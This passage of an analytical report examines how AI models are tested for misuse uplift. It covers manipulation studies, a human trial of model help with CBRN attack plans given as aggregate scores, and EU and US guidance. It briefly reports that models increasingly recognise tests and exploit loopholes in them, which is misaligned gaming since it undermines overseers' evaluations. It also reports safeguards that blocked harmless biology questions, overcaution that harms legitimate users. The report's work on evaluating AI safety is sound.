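DeepMind's manipulation study shows that researchers can measure the effects of manipulation. It is weaker evidence of severe harm, because participants risked only part of a bonus payment. OpenAI's approach relies on detecting misuse after release, when a company can see real campaigns but may be too late to prevent the damage.

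Anthropic also has a threshold for harmful manipulation. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with that threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models. A trial with people could show whether the score reflects real influence.

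### A written rule for uplift

Gupta and colleagues tried to replace case-by-case judgement with a rule. They studied 527 plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, written by people with little or no training in the field. Participants had six hours on the first day. One group used a search engine and a second used a pre-release model. A third started with a search engine, then returned on another day and had four hours to revise their plans with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

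This design gives two measures of uplift:

generative uplift = score of plans written with the model − score of plans written without it

revisionist uplift = score of plans after revision with the model − score of the same plans before

Uplift counts as material only if, on at least one measure of quality, both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Both must also be at least 10% of the scale on that measure (1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 10 percentage points on an estimated chance of success).

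Requiring both kinds of uplift makes false alarms less likely, but a malicious person needs only one of them. If a model helped people write plans from scratch but did not improve existing plans, it would not count as providing material uplift under the rule. The 10% requirement is also hard to meet for rare outcomes. Technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties from a model-assisted biological plan at 2.6%. If the chance without a model were the same, a model would have to raise it to 12.6%, almost five times as high, to meet the requirement.

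A more basic problem with the revisionist comparison is that nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement may come partly from four more hours of work. A group that returned for a second day with only the search engine would have separated the model's effect from that of the extra time.

The study also had supplementary criteria. The table's third column gives the average chance that a model-assisted plan would deliver the weapon or nuclear material, as estimated by the more pessimistic of two expert panels. The fourth gives the level that Gupta and colleagues required, which they based on past plots and thefts.

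| Domain | Plans for which the model gave expert-level help | Estimated chance of delivery | Required level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The model gave expert-level help about equally often in the chemical and radiological domains, but only the radiological plans met the rule for material uplift. Evaluators would have missed this difference if they had judged the model's replies without a control group.

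The required levels are harder to defend. They are lowest where past attackers have failed most, so the 23% that passed for radiological plans would have failed for chemical or biological ones. The required levels affect the claim that the radiological plans were reliable enough to be dangerous, but not the main test for material uplift.

It is also unclear whether the radiological result meets the main rule as written. Exceeding the threshold requires both kinds of uplift. Gupta and colleagues mark it as exceeded but describe significant uplift only for plans written from scratch. The published results should include both differences and their intervals so that readers can apply the rule themselves.

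The developer still acted on the finding before release, adding training against the kinds of radiological help the study had identified and updating its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest, but they don't say how many people took part. The retest also doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or just refuses to share it, which matters if someone later gets past the safeguards.

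This was much closer to real use than a one-message test. Participants held 6,829 conversations with the model, or about 19 for each model-assisted plan. But nobody carried out any of the plans, so even a significant result depends on experts' estimates of what would work.

### What official texts ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes adjusting prompts, tools and computing power, and training the model further where needed. They also agree to match what realistic misusers could get from the model. Testing with a single prompt would rarely meet that standard if the misuser is persistent, but the Code doesn't specify a number of turns.

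The Code also does not require a trial with people in every case. It lists human uplift studies as one possible method, alongside question sets, red-teaming and simulations. Harmful manipulation is among the risks that signatories must assess, so OpenAI, which signed, must assess this risk even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on misuse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it as a marginal-risk approach, meaning that evaluators should measure what a model adds to the tools people already have. Gupta and colleagues note that NIST also wants tests to resemble expected use and to consider the whole chain of tasks leading to harm. Together, these principles favour realistic interaction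 and a control group.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for governments and makes no specific policy recommendations. It warns that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. None of the three texts explicitly requires multi-turn testing or human trials, so a developer can satisfy the wording of all three with quite different evidence.

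### Acting before human trials finish

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. They also report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

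The main argument for caution is that a developer can release a model long before a laboratory trial finishes. The developer can remove a filter later if the trial shows no uplift, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to provide substantial uplift.

However, cautious safeguards can also block harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards diverted many harmless biology questions to an older model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut these blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring subjects such as virology and toxicology. A developer can therefore loosen a safeguard within about two months, whereas laws and regulations usually take longer to change.

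A rough calculation shows where people disagree. Let π be the probability that a model could give serious help, L the harm that a safeguard would prevent each month if it could, and C the monthly cost to legitimate users. The safeguard is worth having during a trial if

π × L > C

If L is 50 times C, the safeguard is worthwhile whenever π is above 2%. In the earlier example of a screening test, a high score raised π to 54% and a low score cut it to 1.5%, so that test alone would be enough to decide. If L is only 1.5 times C, π would have to exceed 67%, so even a high score would not justify the safeguard. Two people who accept the same test result can therefore disagree about whether to adopt the safeguard if they estimate L or C differently.

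CSIS compares two trials to argue against overstating the danger. In one, people without expertise who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. In the other, Active Site's trial, models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the laboratory work. The results are compatible because writing a protocol is only one part of the task. A government that treated the first result as a measure of weapon-making ability would overestimate the danger and might restrict useful research for little benefit.

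Much of the dispute is about wording. High scores on cheap tests can support the claim that a developer has not ruled out that its model could seriously help novices, but not the claim that novices can now make a weapon. A null result with 2025 models cannot show that novices will be unable to make one with later models.

Governments can also act on the physical steps that a model can't perform. CSIS recommends expanding the screening of DNA orders to cover public and private laboratories, which would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. The US government issued a screening framework in 2023, and an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished when CSIS wrote in 2026.
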